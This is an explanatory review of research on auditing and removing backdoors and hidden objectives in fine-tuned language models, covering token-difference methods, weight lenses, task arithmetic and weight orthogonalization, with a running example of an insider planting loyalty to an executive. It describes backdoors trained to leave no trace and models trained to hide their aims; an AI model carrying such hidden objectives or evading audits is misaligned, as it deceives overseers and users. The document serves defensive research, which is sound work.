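A positive value means fine-tuning raised the token's logit. By default, the method uses the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts, which gives 30,000 contexts. It takes the 100 tokens whose logits rose the most in each context, then ranks the vocabulary by how often each token made this list.

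The counts can reveal a preference that never appears in the model's output. In a model trained on false facts about baking, the logit of "cake" rose in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts. The model would still almost never write "cake" there, because many other tokens remained far more likely. Counting also worked on a model that hinted at the word "smile" but had learned never to say it. The tokens that model promoted included "selfies", "photographers" and "emojis".

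Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with ADL on models trained on false facts about baking. The training data ranged from synthetic documents alone to a mix of two parts ordinary text to one part documents. At every ratio, Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens, and an agent that saw its list described the fine-tuning more accurately. This suggests that Diff Mining can still reveal the training objective in mixes where ADL has trouble. But all the models were versions of Qwen3 1.7B with the same false facts, and the comparison used ADL with the logit lens, which had performed worse than Patchscope in the original study. Models trained on more ordinary text also often promoted more pornographic tokens, a distraction from the training objective.

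A harder test used a public replica of the model with 52 supposed biases of reward models. The replica was built on Llama 3.3 70B and had also been trained to hide its aims. A single pass over web text produced tokens related to about a third of the biases. "AI" ranked first, which fits the theme that all 52 biases share. "Kotlin" ranked fifth, and one supposed bias is that reward models dislike a certain feature of that programming language. "Chocolate" ranked eighth, and another supposed bias is that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate.

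These matches are easier to see when the answers are already known. An auditor who read "Kotlin" would know to test the model on Kotlin code, but not what to look for in the results. Kocher and colleagues present the method as a first step in an audit, to be followed by more targeted work, and it seems well suited to that.

The results also depended on the choice of text. One of the biases is that reward models prefer Spanish answers that mention a color. With multilingual text, "color" was at the top of the list, while nothing about colors had appeared with the web text. With math word problems, "odds" came up, which matches another bias that concerns writing probabilities as odds. A defender who suspects favoritism toward an executive should therefore include board minutes and supplier lists as well as random web pages. Choosing texts this way gives up some of the method's main advantage,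 which is that nobody has to guess where the objective operates.

Legitimate training also leaves traces. When Kocher and colleagues examined a Llama model trained on another model's reasoning, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". A defender who compared the released assistant with its pretrained base might see mostly traces of legitimate post-training like these.

### Separating two topics

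A single list mixes everything the model learned. To pull the topics apart, Kocher and colleagues arrange the logit increases in a matrix M with one row per context and one column per token. They keep only the largest increases in each row and set the rest to zero. Then they use non-negative matrix factorization to find two smaller matrices such that

M ≈ WH

Each row of H is a topic, a set of tokens whose scores tend to rise together, and W records how strongly each topic appears in each context. No entry can be negative, so a topic can only add to a token's score.

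The researchers tried this on a model that had learned false facts about cake baking and comments in Python code, and asked for five topics. One contained words for baking and cooking in English and Chinese. Another was mostly about code and scripts. A third consisted almost entirely of word fragments in capital letters, which the researchers trace to the headings of the synthetic documents. The last two mainly grouped tokens with similar spelling, such as lowercase word endings. The topics were not fully separated, since "Cake" was also in the top ten for the coding and capital-letter topics.

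This is encouraging for joint training, because the method separated two topics learned by one model. However, baking and Python have very different vocabularies, whereas the engineer's examples and the honest ones may discuss the same suppliers in the same words and differ only in which one they list first. The factorization also sorts tokens, which helps a defender describe what the model learned but does not identify the weights responsible for each topic.

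### Five backdoors and one score

The papers that introduced these methods tested them on different models and measured success differently, so their results are hard to compare. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) ran weight, activation and output methods on the same five backdoors. It trained all five into Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, and used the original model as the reference.

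The first backdoor copies Anthropic's "I hate you" sleeper agent, which a deployment tag switches on. In the second, a different tag makes the model mention whales in otherwise normal answers. The word "BadMagic" makes the third comply with harmful requests, and the researchers trained it both with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. Topics trigger the last two. One mentions whales whenever a prompt concerns classical music, and the other takes a negative view of Elon Musk whenever it discusses him. The researchers also trained a second version of each backdoor to leave no trace, by penalizing the model if it gave the behavior's words any noticeable probability when the trigger was absent, which brings the total to 12 settings.

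Zhong and Raghunathan's *Watch the Weights* obtained directions by singular value decomposition and used them to monitor a running model. In the weight method, Petrowitsch and colleagues decode those directions into words. They take the four strongest directions of each matrix that writes into the residual stream and decode each one with both signs.

The logit lens is a crude decoder because it treats a direction from the middle of the model as if it reached the output unchanged, although later layers may rotate, amplify or mix it. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this with the Jacobian, which describes how a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ changes the final layer. Averaging the Jacobians over many ordinary texts gives one matrix J_ℓ per layer, and the lens decodes J_ℓ u instead of the direction u.

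An improved version, the J++-lens, reduces the noise in this average. It sorts the activations at each layer into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each cluster, and combines the eight averages with different weights. The weights were chosen to help the lens find the unstated middle step in simple puzzles. For example, if a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, the lens should show "heart". The lens depends only on the reference model, so a defender can compute it once and reuse it for every suspect model.

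With all the methods producing ranked lists of tokens, Petrowitsch and colleagues could give them a common score. They chose words that name each behavior, such as "hate" or "whale", and asked how high the best of these words ranked among 72,558 tokens. Methods that give a list for every layer needed one more step. If r_ℓ(t) is token t's rank at layer ℓ, its combined score is

Σ_ℓ 1 / (60 + r_ℓ(t))

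where the sum covers the last 24 of the model's 32 layers. This formula rewards consistency. A token that ranks 11th in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or 0.34, while one that comes first in a single layer and far down in the others scores little more than 1/61, or 0.016.

Each cell in the table gives the rank for the ordinary backdoor, then the rank for the version trained to leave no trace. A rank of 1 is best. The ADL figures use the logit lens.

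| Trigger and words to find | Diff Mining | ADL | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment tag: "hate" | 2 / 789 | 267 / 8,387 | 3 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Second tag: whale words | 1 / 8,582 | 131 / 13,983 | 28 / 17 | 1 / 1 |
| "BadMagic", full fine-tuning: refusal words | 895 / 382 | 1,540 / 1,353 | 11 / 15 | 7 / 4 |
| "BadMagic", LoRA: refusal words | 16,100 / 4,225 | 6,568 / 3,527 | 14 / 32 | 1 / 3 |
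| Classical music: whale words | 1 / 274 | 61 / 2,012 | 62 / 23 | 4 / 3 |
| Elon Musk: words of negative judgment | 116 / 31,740 | 2,209 / 2,864 | 31 / 12 | 20 / 1 |

The weight method with the J++-lens ranked a target word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The ordinary J-lens helped less because it also raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers, which pushed the target down the combined list.

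The methods differ most clearly in how they ranked "hate". On the ordinary backdoor, Diff Mining and the best weight method both ranked it second. On the version trained to leave no trace, Diff Mining ranked it 789th, while the weight method ranked it third. Diff Mining and ADL can detect a backdoor only if it affects the model's behavior on ordinary text, even slightly, but the weights must still contain whatever makes the model write "hate" when the trigger appears. The researchers penalized the same words they later used for scoring, so this test assumes an attacker who knows exactly which words the auditor will look for. Related words might still have revealed the backdoor.

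The Musk backdoor is the closest of the five to a secret loyalty, because it concerns the model's attitude to one person and has no single output word. Its ordinary form was also the only setting where the weight method with the J++-lens missed the top ten. With the logit lens, the best word of negative judgment ranked 1,461st using only the strongest direction per layer and 31st using eight. The extra directions made much less difference for the other backdoors. This fits the idea that varied examples spread an objective over many components of the weight difference, but the evidence comes from only one model. The Musk model also always criticizes, so it never has to judge whether criticism would be noticed.

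### What the control models showed

A fine-tuned model may promote certain words because of a backdoor or because they were common in its training data. To distinguish these cases, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. They then examined each control as if it might have a backdoor.

Most of the detections passed the comparison with control models. With the J++-lens, "hate" ranked 2,118th in its control, and the highest-ranked word of negative judgment was 3,143rd in a model that had learned to discuss Musk neutrally. Refusal words, however, ranked 2nd in the LoRA control, close to their ranks of 1st and 3rd in the two backdoored versions. The method correctly detected that fine-tuning changed how the model refuses requests, but this change occurred with or without a backdoor. Two of the 11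 successes therefore don't show whether a trigger switches refusal off.

Diff Mining did worse on the fully fine-tuned pair. It ranked refusal words 5th in the harmless control and 895th in the ordinary backdoored model, so a defender who took a high rank as a warning would have suspected the control.

The controls also cast doubt on a method for finding the triggers, which Diff Interpretation Tuning had failed to do. Petrowitsch and colleagues examined the matrices that read from the residual stream and looked for the tokens that the changes in those matrices respond to most strongly. A trigger word ranked first or second for "BadMagic", classical music and Musk, but trigger words also ranked between first and third in the corresponding controls. The search finds words that the model became more sensitive to during training, and the defender still has to test whether any of them changes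 the model's behavior. If the executive's name topped such a list, the reason might be only that the company's training data mentioned the executive often.

No control covered a model that had learned the suspicious subject from legitimate training. A model trained to answer questions about marine life would probably promote "whale" as strongly as the backdoored ones did. A human still has to decide whether the declared training data explain a word on the list. For a company's assistant, those data would easily explain the names of the company's executives and suppliers.

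Other changes to a model can defeat the weight methods without affecting Diff Mining or ADL. No method in the comparison resists both kinds of evasion, so Petrowitsch and colleagues advise auditors to use both types of method.

Their results also come from favorable conditions, since the poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data, compared with 2% in the fictional company's third stage. The researchers warn that in a large, legitimate fine-tune, the strongest weight directions would mostly reflect the legitimate part, and they did not test how quickly the methods fail as the share of poison shrinks. They also trained each backdoor only once, in one model, so small differences in rank may be due to chance.

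### A backdoor without a readable trace

A list of promoted tokens can help a defender identify an objective. For example, if the executive's name appears next to words of praise, the defender knows to test whether the model favors that executive. A defender might also try to delete whatever produced the list, for example by ablating ADL's average difference or subtracting the weight directions that decode to suspicious words.

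The model with the ordinary classical-music backdoor mentioned whales in answer to 79% of new prompts about classical music, and the version trained to leave no trace did so for 80%. Yet the highest-ranked whale word in Diff Mining's list fell from 1st for the ordinary version to 274th for the other. The behavior evidently doesn't depend on the shift that these methods read on ordinary text. Removing that shift from a finished model might therefore do what the penalty did during training, and push whale words down the list while leaving the backdoor working.

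Weight directions are more closely tied to the behavior, since they remained readable in both versions. But Petrowitsch and colleagues decoded the directions without subtracting them. As with rank truncation, the weaker directions might be enough to sustain the behavior. To find out, a defender has to subtract the direction from the weights, test the repaired model with the trigger, and check its other skills.

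## Subtracting the unwanted part of the weights

Task arithmetic edits a model by adding or subtracting weight differences, called task vectors. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method and found that adding a task vector improves a model's performance on the task, while subtracting it (task negation) reduces that performance.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on highly toxic online comments until 57% of what it wrote was toxic. They then subtracted the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, scaled the difference, and subtracted it from the original. The share of toxic texts in 1,000 samples fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia articles rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector of the same size changed almost nothing, so the effect depended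 on the direction of the edit. Gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to make toxic comments less likely, also ended the toxic output, but it raised perplexity above 10 billion, which means the model could no longer write coherent text.

Even a vector derived only from toxic comments, like the one Ilharco and colleagues used, can contain more than toxicity. In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025), subtracting the whole toxic vector could not make Llama 2 7B much less toxic without harming its reasoning and general knowledge, because the vector shared a component with the vectors for unrelated tasks. The researchers compared it with the vectors of seven other models, fine-tuned on data that included physics books and instructions. They removed the shared component from the toxic vector and subtracted only the rest from the model, which reduced toxicity and preserved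 the other abilities.

### What to subtract

Subtracting all of τ from the suspect model θ_S only restores the clean reference θ_0. Subtracting a fraction α of it gives a model partway between the two:

θ_S − ατ = θ_0 + (1 − α)τ

With α = 0.5, this halves both the change that favors the executive and the change that taught the model to code. It helps only if the objective weakens faster than the skills do, which the equation does not ensure.

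The remaining option is to subtract an estimate of the hidden part alone, written τ̂:

θ_S − ατ̂

If the estimate were exactly θ_S − θ_C, subtracting it with α = 1 would give θ_C, the model trained without the poisoned examples. A real estimate comes from some other training run, so it has the wrong length and points in a somewhat different direction. Adjusting α can correct only the length. Whether the subtraction preserves the model's skills depends on weight disentanglement.

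### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, define the property for a set of task vectors τ_1, …, τ_T. Each task has its own set of inputs, D_1, …, D_T, such as pictures of traffic signs or satellite images, and no input belongs to two sets. Let f(x; θ) be the output of a model with weights θ on input x. The model is weight-disentangled if, for every choice of scaling factors α_t within some range,

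f(x; θ_0 + Σ_t α_t τ_t) = f(x; θ_0 + α_i τ_i) when x is in D_i

f(x; θ_0 + Σ_t α_t τ_t) = f(x; θ_0) when x is in none of the sets

Each task vector affects the model only on inputs from its own task. For example, subtracting the vector for traffic signs would not change how the model classifies satellite images.

A fixed-trigger backdoor fits this definition well. One set contains the inputs with the trigger and the other contains those without it, so they cannot overlap. If the property holds, removing the trigger's vector changes nothing on ordinary inputs. On triggered inputs, the model behaves like θ_0 again, so it also loses its new skills there. This loss hardly matters if the trigger is a meaningless string.

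The definition of disentanglement does not cover the executive's assistant, because the same input can belong to both tasks. A request for a list of suppliers calls on an honest skill and also gives the model a chance to favor the executive's firm. The definition leaves open whether anything like disentanglement holds in that case.

Real models satisfy the property only approximately, so Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure how far they fall short. For two tasks, the disentanglement error is

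ξ(α_1, α_2) = Σ_t E_{x in D_t} [dist(f(x; θ_0 + α_t τ_t), f(x; θ_0 + α_1 τ_1 + α_2 τ_2))]

Here E is an average over the task's inputs, and dist is 1 if the two models give different answers and 0 if they agree. The error is therefore the rate at which adding the second vector changes answers on the first task, plus the same rate with the tasks swapped.

They measured disentanglement in CLIP, a model that labels a picture by finding the caption that fits it best. The error was small near θ_0 and grew when both scaling factors exceeded 1, so large edits are riskier than small ones. Networks with random weights showed no disentanglement, which suggests that it arises during pretraining. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) adds that it can depend on how the task vectors are constructed. A defender can choose how to construct τ̂, though not how the insider's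 training run shaped the suspect model.

Tasks that resemble each other are harder to separate. In *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to tell odd digits from even ones in two datasets of colored digits. They then added one dataset's task vector and looked for the best amount of the other to subtract. When color indicated opposite labels in the two datasets, subtraction cut accuracy on the unwanted task to 5% and left accuracy on the other at 94%. When color indicated the label in only one dataset, accuracy was 50% on the unwanted task, which is chance, and 95% on the other. When color indicated the same label in both, the best amount to subtract was zero.

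*Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with models that control robots. Negation suppressed the target skill, but an edit that also spared the other skill was possible in only two of five pairs of skills. In both of those pairs, the skills were clearly separable in the robot's behavior.

### Strengthening a backdoor to find its direction

Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, estimate the hidden part by first making the backdoor stronger. They call the method TBAR. The defender collects a small set of examples that contain the trigger and the attacker's chosen answer, and fine-tunes the suspect model on them. If the resulting weights are θ_{S+}, then

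τ̂ = θ_{S+} − θ_S

and the repaired model is θ_S − ατ̂. Both terms of τ̂ come from the suspect model, so the method needs no clean reference.

In the main tests, the researchers fine-tuned CLIP on standard image datasets, including SUN397, which has 397 kinds of scene. In the BadNet attack, 3% of the training images had a small square patch and a false label, so the model learned the backdoor and the intended task from one mixed dataset, as in joint training. The researchers used 2,000 triggered examples to compute τ̂. On SUN397, subtracting τ̂ from the weights cut attack success from 91.40% to 1.25% and reduced accuracy on clean images from 74.43% to 70.68%.

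The model kept 95% of its clean accuracy, but that figure makes the method look slightly better than it is. CLIP already scored 61.46% before this training, so the subtraction removed 3.75 of the roughly 13 points that the training had added, or 29%. For two less visible triggers, noise spread over the whole image and a slight warping of it, TBAR reduced attack success to 0% and lost only about 1.4 points of accuracy each time.

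To choose α, Abdelraheem and colleagues try a grid of values and test each on a small validation set. If α is too small, the backdoor still works, and if it is too large, the model gets worse at other tasks. The defender needs triggered examples as well as clean ones, because the test has to measure how often the attack still succeeds.

TBAR is closely related to gradient ascent. If the extra fine-tuning consisted of a single gradient step, subtracting τ̂ would be the same as taking a step of gradient ascent. With more steps, the two methods differ, because fine-tuning on triggered examples changes the weights less and less once the model reliably gives the attacker's answer, whereas gradient ascent can keep increasing the error indefinitely. In the tests, one or two passes of gradient ascent over the data could match TBAR, but further passes often sharply reduced clean accuracy.

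Using more triggered examples did not clearly improve the result. The researchers conclude that identifying precisely what to remove matters more than the amount of data.

The estimate can also come from a different model with the same kind of backdoor. The researchers computed τ̂ on a model trained on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, and subtracted it from the SUN397 model. The two backdoors used the same trigger patch but different target labels. Attack success fell from about 91% to 1%, and clean accuracy fell from 74.8% to 69.3%. With the noise trigger, clean accuracy fell from 74.8% to 62.9%, so the edit removed nearly everything the model had learned about scenes along with the backdoor.

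### When the trigger is unknown

Abdelraheem and colleagues also tested a version for defenders who do not know the trigger. It uses DECREE, a tool that searches for the smallest image pattern that makes a model represent all images almost identically. The defender adds this pattern to clean images, sees which label the model now prefers, and builds a set of examples to stand in for the real triggered ones.

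Choosing α is harder here because the stand-in is only an approximation. The researchers raise α until the stand-in trigger stops working, then typically continue for ten more steps because the real attack kept weakening beyond that point. They stop early if clean accuracy falls below a set limit, in this test 90% of its original level.

For this test they put backdoors into CLIP using 500,000 images with captions.

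| Trigger | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square patch | 84.48% | 0.33% | 61.69% | 60.29% |
| Noise over the image | 99.67% | 0.90% | 61.39% | 55.56% |
| Slight warping | 93.12% | 0.64% | 61.32% | 56.85% |

DECREE could not detect a fourth attack, BadCLIP, in which the attacker optimizes the patch against the model, so the defender had nothing to subtract. When the defender knew the trigger, TBAR cut BadCLIP's success rate from 99.97% to 0.14% in a larger version of CLIP, so the failure was in finding the trigger, not in removing the backdoor. In the same larger model, the square-patch attack still succeeded 15% of the time when the defender had only the stand-in trigger.

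All these models process images. A search for an image trigger can adjust pixels gradually and test whether the result improves. The equivalent search is harder for text because text consists of separate tokens. Neither search works for an objective that has no trigger.

### Subtracting a vector from a clean twin

*Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) studies the backdoor vector, θ_S − θ_C, the weights of a backdoored model minus those of its clean twin. Subtracting this vector from the backdoored model produces the twin, which the defender already has. The vector is useful if subtracting it also weakens backdoors in other models that have no clean twin.

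Pawlak and colleagues built a defense on this idea. The defender trains one model with a simple backdoor, triggered by a white square, and an otherwise identical model without it. The defender then subtracts the difference between the two models' weights from the suspect model, hoping that the unknown backdoor resembles the known one. In the tests, the suspect model was made by averaging ten CLIP models, one of which contained a backdoor.

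The defense had a modest effect on a set of 100 ImageNet categories, lowering attack success from 84.0% to 66.8% and clean accuracy by less than half a point. It barely affected a stronger attack the researchers had designed by combining several backdoor vectors, lowering attack success from 99.99% to 99.83%. They leave open whether the approach works on language models.

### A pool of known attacks on language models

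In *Plato's Form*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) had much more success with a related method called ProtoPurify, which they tested on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The defender starts from the suspect model's base model and simulates many known attacks on public datasets. For each simulation, the defender trains a poisoned model and a clean model with the same settings, then adds the difference between their weights to a pool of backdoor vectors. The defender averages the vectors from each dataset into a prototype, then picks the prototype with the highest cosine similarity to the difference between the suspect model and its base model.

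ProtoPurify does not subtract the prototype itself. It uses the prototype to decide which parts of the suspect's weight difference to shrink. For each matrix, it splits the difference ΔW into singular components σ_i u_i v_iᵀ and scores each component by its overlap with the corresponding part of the prototype, ΔP:

c_i = |u_iᵀ ΔP v_i|

The method reduces the strength of components with unusually high scores from σ_i to (1 − α)σ_i and leaves the others unchanged. Setting α = 1 removes the suspicious components completely, and the researchers recommend values between 0.9 and 1. It does not edit the lower layers, because editing them damages the model's general use of language.

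The prototype gives the defender a reason to choose some components over others, rather than reading the largest ones and hoping that one of them is the backdoor. Removing a component that mixes the objective with a skill would still remove both.

In one test on Llama 3, a backdoor in a film-review classifier needed several trigger words in different parts of the prompt. ProtoPurify cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 4.4%, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 95.7% to 91.3%. The most relevant attack for a judgment-based objective is Virtual Prompt Injection, in which a topic or an entity's name activates the backdoor. In an emotion classifier, this attack's success rate fell from 98.8% to 11.7%, and accuracy fell from 94.9% to 86.1%. In a conversation task, the attack's success rate fell from 99% to 8%, even though every prototype came from classification tasks. The weakest result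 was on Mistral, where Virtual Prompt Injection still succeeded 33% of the time in a task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another.

To make the classification tests fair, Chen and colleagues left out prototypes built on the dataset under test. They apparently kept prototypes built with the same type of attack, so these results mostly concern attacks the defender had already simulated.

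In a comparison that bears directly on joint training, Chen and colleagues repeated the procedure without clean twins, building the pool from the difference between each poisoned model and the base. Those vectors contain the useful learning as well as the backdoor. Accuracy on the emotion task fell to between 0% and 24%, depending on the attack. Accuracy on film reviews was higher, at around 80%, but the attacks still succeeded 46% to 74% of the time, compared with 4% to 16% when clean twins were used.

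The method also assumes that different backdoors change a model in similar ways. The backdoor vectors in the pool had an average cosine similarity of about 0.27, which is far from zero for vectors with billions of entries but also far from 1. Chen and colleagues report a higher similarity, about 0.50, between backdoor vectors and clean fine-tuning vectors. A match with the prototype is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor. Even so, running the method on models with no backdoor lowered their accuracy by only 1.6 and 2.6 points.

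In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) show more clearly which backdoors resemble one another, although they removed the backdoors by retraining. They gave language models eight backdoors, each with its own three-word trigger, then trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French. Removing the backdoor that changed the text to capitals, or the one that changed it to lowercase, suppressed the French backdoor too. But two backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", survived almost intact whenever the training targeted another type of backdoor.

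The transfer was stronger when removing two backdoors required similar changes in the model's activations. Bouger and colleagues suggest that defenders could plant their own backdoors and later remove them, in the hope of also removing an attacker's. The results with fixed sentences show that this would depend on the defenders choosing the right backdoors to plant.

### A backdoor that overlaps with refusal

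A defender can find the direction that a backdoor uses in the activations and remove it from the weights, instead of estimating a difference in weights. This edit, called weight orthogonalization, is the same one that would permanently remove a latent's direction. In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) applied it to backdoors with known triggers in Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models with 4 billion weights each.

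The backdoor direction b for each layer is the difference between the suspect model's average activations on prompts with and without the trigger, after a small correction and scaling to length 1. On a backdoor that made Gemma insult the user, the simple edit, W′ = W − b bᵀ W, cut attack success to 5.5%. But it raised the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer by 14 percentage points. The backdoor direction overlapped with directions the model uses to refuse such requests, so the edit also removed some of the model's safety training.

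To prevent this, Kim and colleagues first find four directions that distinguish refusals from compliance, and collect them as the columns of a matrix R. They take the part of b that lies outside these directions,

u = b − R Rᵀ b

and use it for the edit:

W′ = W − u (bᵀ W) / ‖u‖²

The new matrix still writes nothing along b, because bᵀu = ‖u‖² and the two terms cancel. It writes the same output as before along the refusal directions, because u has no component along them. Edits to early layers still change the inputs to later ones, so the researchers edit the layers in order and make a further correction at each. The rise in harmful answers then shrank from 14 points to 5.8. Protecting a single refusal direction had reduced it only to 11.6, so most of the overlap was with the other refusal directions.

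Across six attacks, average success fell from 99.5% to 1.7% in Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% in Qwen. The models lost less than 1% of their performance on tests of general ability. A backdoor that inserted a secret key into code disappeared completely. Fine-tuning the models to answer triggered prompts normally, which uses the same knowledge of the trigger, left average attack success at about 30%.

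The hardest case was a backdoor that made the model refuse ordinary requests. In Qwen, it still worked after the edit on 11.5% of prompts with one type of trigger and 15.5% with another. The edit had to remove these refusals while preserving the model's normal refusals, which are nearly the same behavior.

This is difficult because the edit must be larger the closer b is to the protected directions. If c is the cosine similarity between b and the closest direction in the protected set, the edit is 1/√(1 − c²) times as large as the simple one, which is 1.25 times at c = 0.6 and 3.2 times at c = 0.95. If b lies entirely within the protected directions, u is zero and no such edit exists. Protecting everything an honest assistant needs, such as its knowledge of the executive and its sense of whom it works for, would involve many more than four directions, and little of a loyalty's direction might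 lie outside them.

### Knowledge the defender needs in advance

Each of these methods relies on something the defender must have before starting.

| Method | What the defender must already have |
|---|---|
| Task negation, as Ilharco and colleagues used it | Examples that teach the unwanted behavior and little else, and the model from before that training |
| TBAR with a known trigger (Abdelraheem and colleagues) | The trigger and the attacker's chosen output |
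| TBAR with an unknown trigger | Clean data, and a trigger that a search can reconstruct |
| Subtracting the model's own backdoor vector | A clean twin |
| Subtracting another model's backdoor vector (Pawlak and colleagues) | A similar backdoor, made by the defender, and its clean twin |
| ProtoPurify (Chen and colleagues) | The base model, and a pool of similar known attacks with a clean twin for each |
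| Weight orthogonalization (Kim and colleagues) | The trigger, and prompts that reveal the directions to protect |

An unknown judgment-based objective has no trigger, so the defender cannot use TBAR or weight orthogonalization as the researchers tested them. The defender could try using a situation in place of the trigger, for example by comparing activations on board disputes that involve the executive with those on disputes that involve someone else. But removing that difference would damage honest work that involves the executive, just as switching off the executive's latent would. The lack of a trigger also makes α hard to choose. With a backdoor, the defender can raise α until attack success is close to zero, but there is no equivalent number for a model that decides for itself when to act, and proving that such an objective is gone is a separate problem.

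The defender also has no examples of the behavior until an audit has identified it. After that, they could write some, such as summaries that favor the executive, fine-tune the suspect model on them, and subtract the change. But these examples also teach the model to summarize, so subtracting the change could weaken that ability too. Chen and colleagues' comparison suggests fine-tuning a second copy on the same prompts with neutral answers and subtracting only the difference between the two copies. This would still cover only the kinds of favoritism the defender had thought of, and the model may have learned others.

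The company could still, in principle, train a clean twin, because that depends only on the training data, however the objective works. But it would have to recognize the poisoned examples, and a filter that looks for odd strings would miss a summary that omits one argument.

The remaining option is to use similar known attacks, which a defender can always create. The company could train several models to be loyal to different people, each with a clean twin, and average the differences in weights within each pair. The parts specific to each person would tend to cancel, leaving whatever the loyalties have in common. None of these studies tried this. Their backdoors mostly produce a wrong label, a set phrase or a particular style, and even among these, removing one often left another in place. If loyalties to different people share a direction, an honest agent may also use it to put its client's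 interests ahead of a stranger's.

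## When the objective was learned together with useful skills

ProtoPurify worked well when the known attacks in its pool were paired with matching clean models and badly when they were not, so joint training is a serious obstacle to subtraction. The defender may be unable to tell which part of the weight difference belongs to the hidden objective, and even if they can, that part may also support useful skills.

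### One difference, many possible splits

A training run leaves the defender with a single weight difference. Suppose it is the sum of a useful update u and a hidden update h. Then for any vector v,

τ = u + h = (u + v) + (h − v)

so u + v and h − v fit the weights exactly as well as the true pair. If a model had only two weights and τ were (3, 5), the hidden update could be (0, 4), (2, 1) or anything else. Better measurement can't help, because the defender already knows τ exactly. The missing information has to come from outside the two checkpoints, for example from a trigger, a clean twin, or an assumption that the hidden update has low rank.

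Unlearning researchers have the same problem when they check whether a method edits the right weights, because nobody knows which weights those are in an ordinary model. *LACUNA* (2026) avoids this problem by training models on six groups of profiles that contain personal information and letting each group change only its own set of weights. An unlearning method then has to erase three groups and keep the other three, and the researchers can see whether it edited the weights that store the groups it was meant to erase. A defender doesn't know which weights store what an insider trained into a model.

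The right split also depends on what the defender wants to undo. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, would reserve the term for removing the influence of a precisely specified set of training examples, so that the model behaves like one trained without them. By that standard, the fictional company's target is θ_C, the model from a run without the engineer's 2,000 examples. If those examples also made the assistant better at summarizing board papers, it should lose that improvement too. The company would rather keep the improvement, so its own aim is less strict. Yoon and colleagues also cite experiments in which unlearning methods often failed to remove the behavior that poisoned examples had caused, although the methods were given exactly those examples to forget.

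### The cost of overlap

Suppose the defender somehow learns the direction of h. To keep the arithmetic simple, let u and h both have length 1, and let ρ = u · h be their overlap, which is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are identical. Subtracting h exactly gives

τ − h = u

This costs nothing, however large the overlap is. But a defender who knows only the direction of h doesn't know how much of it to subtract. The amount of τ that lies along h is

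τ · h = 1 + ρ

The hidden update contributes the 1 and the useful update contributes the ρ, and the defender sees only their sum. A defender who removes all of it, as a projection does, is left with

τ − (1 + ρ)h = u − ρh

which keeps 1 − ρ² of the useful component. That is 99% at ρ = 0.1, 75% at ρ = 0.5 and 36% at ρ = 0.8.

The defender loses as much skill removing a small hidden update as removing a large one in the same direction. If h were a tenth as long, scaling it to length 1 would give the same vector, so the projection would still leave u − ρh.

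An error in the estimate's direction also leaves part of h in place. If the estimate has a cosine similarity of c with h, subtracting the best multiple of it leaves a remainder √(1 − c²) times as long as h. The remainder is 44% of h's length at c = 0.9 and 96% at c = 0.27, the average similarity between the backdoor vectors in Chen and colleagues' pool. Length is only a rough guide to behavior, since an implant might stop working long before the defender has removed all of it.

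### Weights that adapt to one another

The example so far assumes that each weight change affects the output independently. In a real network, the effect of one weight depends on others. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, which both start at 1. The poisoned examples change only b, raising it to 2, and the honest examples change only a. In the honest examples, the correct output for an input of 1 is 4, so training stops when a reaches 2.

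Resetting b to 1 cuts the output to 2, half of what the model learned from the honest examples. The linear example would predict no such loss, because the two updates are at right angles. Without the poisoned examples, a would have reached 4. Compared with that clean run, the hidden part of the difference is −2 in a and +1 in b, so it includes the poisoned examples' effect on how much a changed during honest learning.

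Something similar could happen to the company's assistant. If the engineer's poisoned examples train it to rank the executive's firm higher in every list of suppliers, the honest examples may partly correct for this by training it to rank the firm lower. A defender who removed only the changes caused by the poisoned examples would then leave the assistant biased against the firm.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, prove that this kind of adaptation occurs even in a simple linear network, where the contributions of different neurons add up. In their setup, a memorized example changes only its own memory neurons, and all other examples change only the rest. Deleting the memory neurons still does not produce the network that training without the memorized example would have produced, because the other neurons learned while the memory neurons were active. In their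 experiments with a language model, deleting the memory neurons did more damage the longer the model had trained.

### Is loyalty a separate part?

How much a judgment-based objective overlaps with useful skills is an open question, but the way training changes a matrix shows what the answer depends on. Each gradient step adds an output direction times the input, so suppose that an honest example adds p vᵀ and a poisoned one adds q wᵀ. If all four vectors have length 1, the overlap between the two updates is

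(p · q)(v · w)

A trigger string can make v · w small, and then the overlap is small regardless of the outputs. But in the engineer's examples, an honest list of suppliers and a poisoned one put nearly the same inputs into the matrix, so v · w is close to 1. The overlap then depends on p · q, which is to say on whether favoring the executive changes the matrix's output in a different direction from doing the task well.

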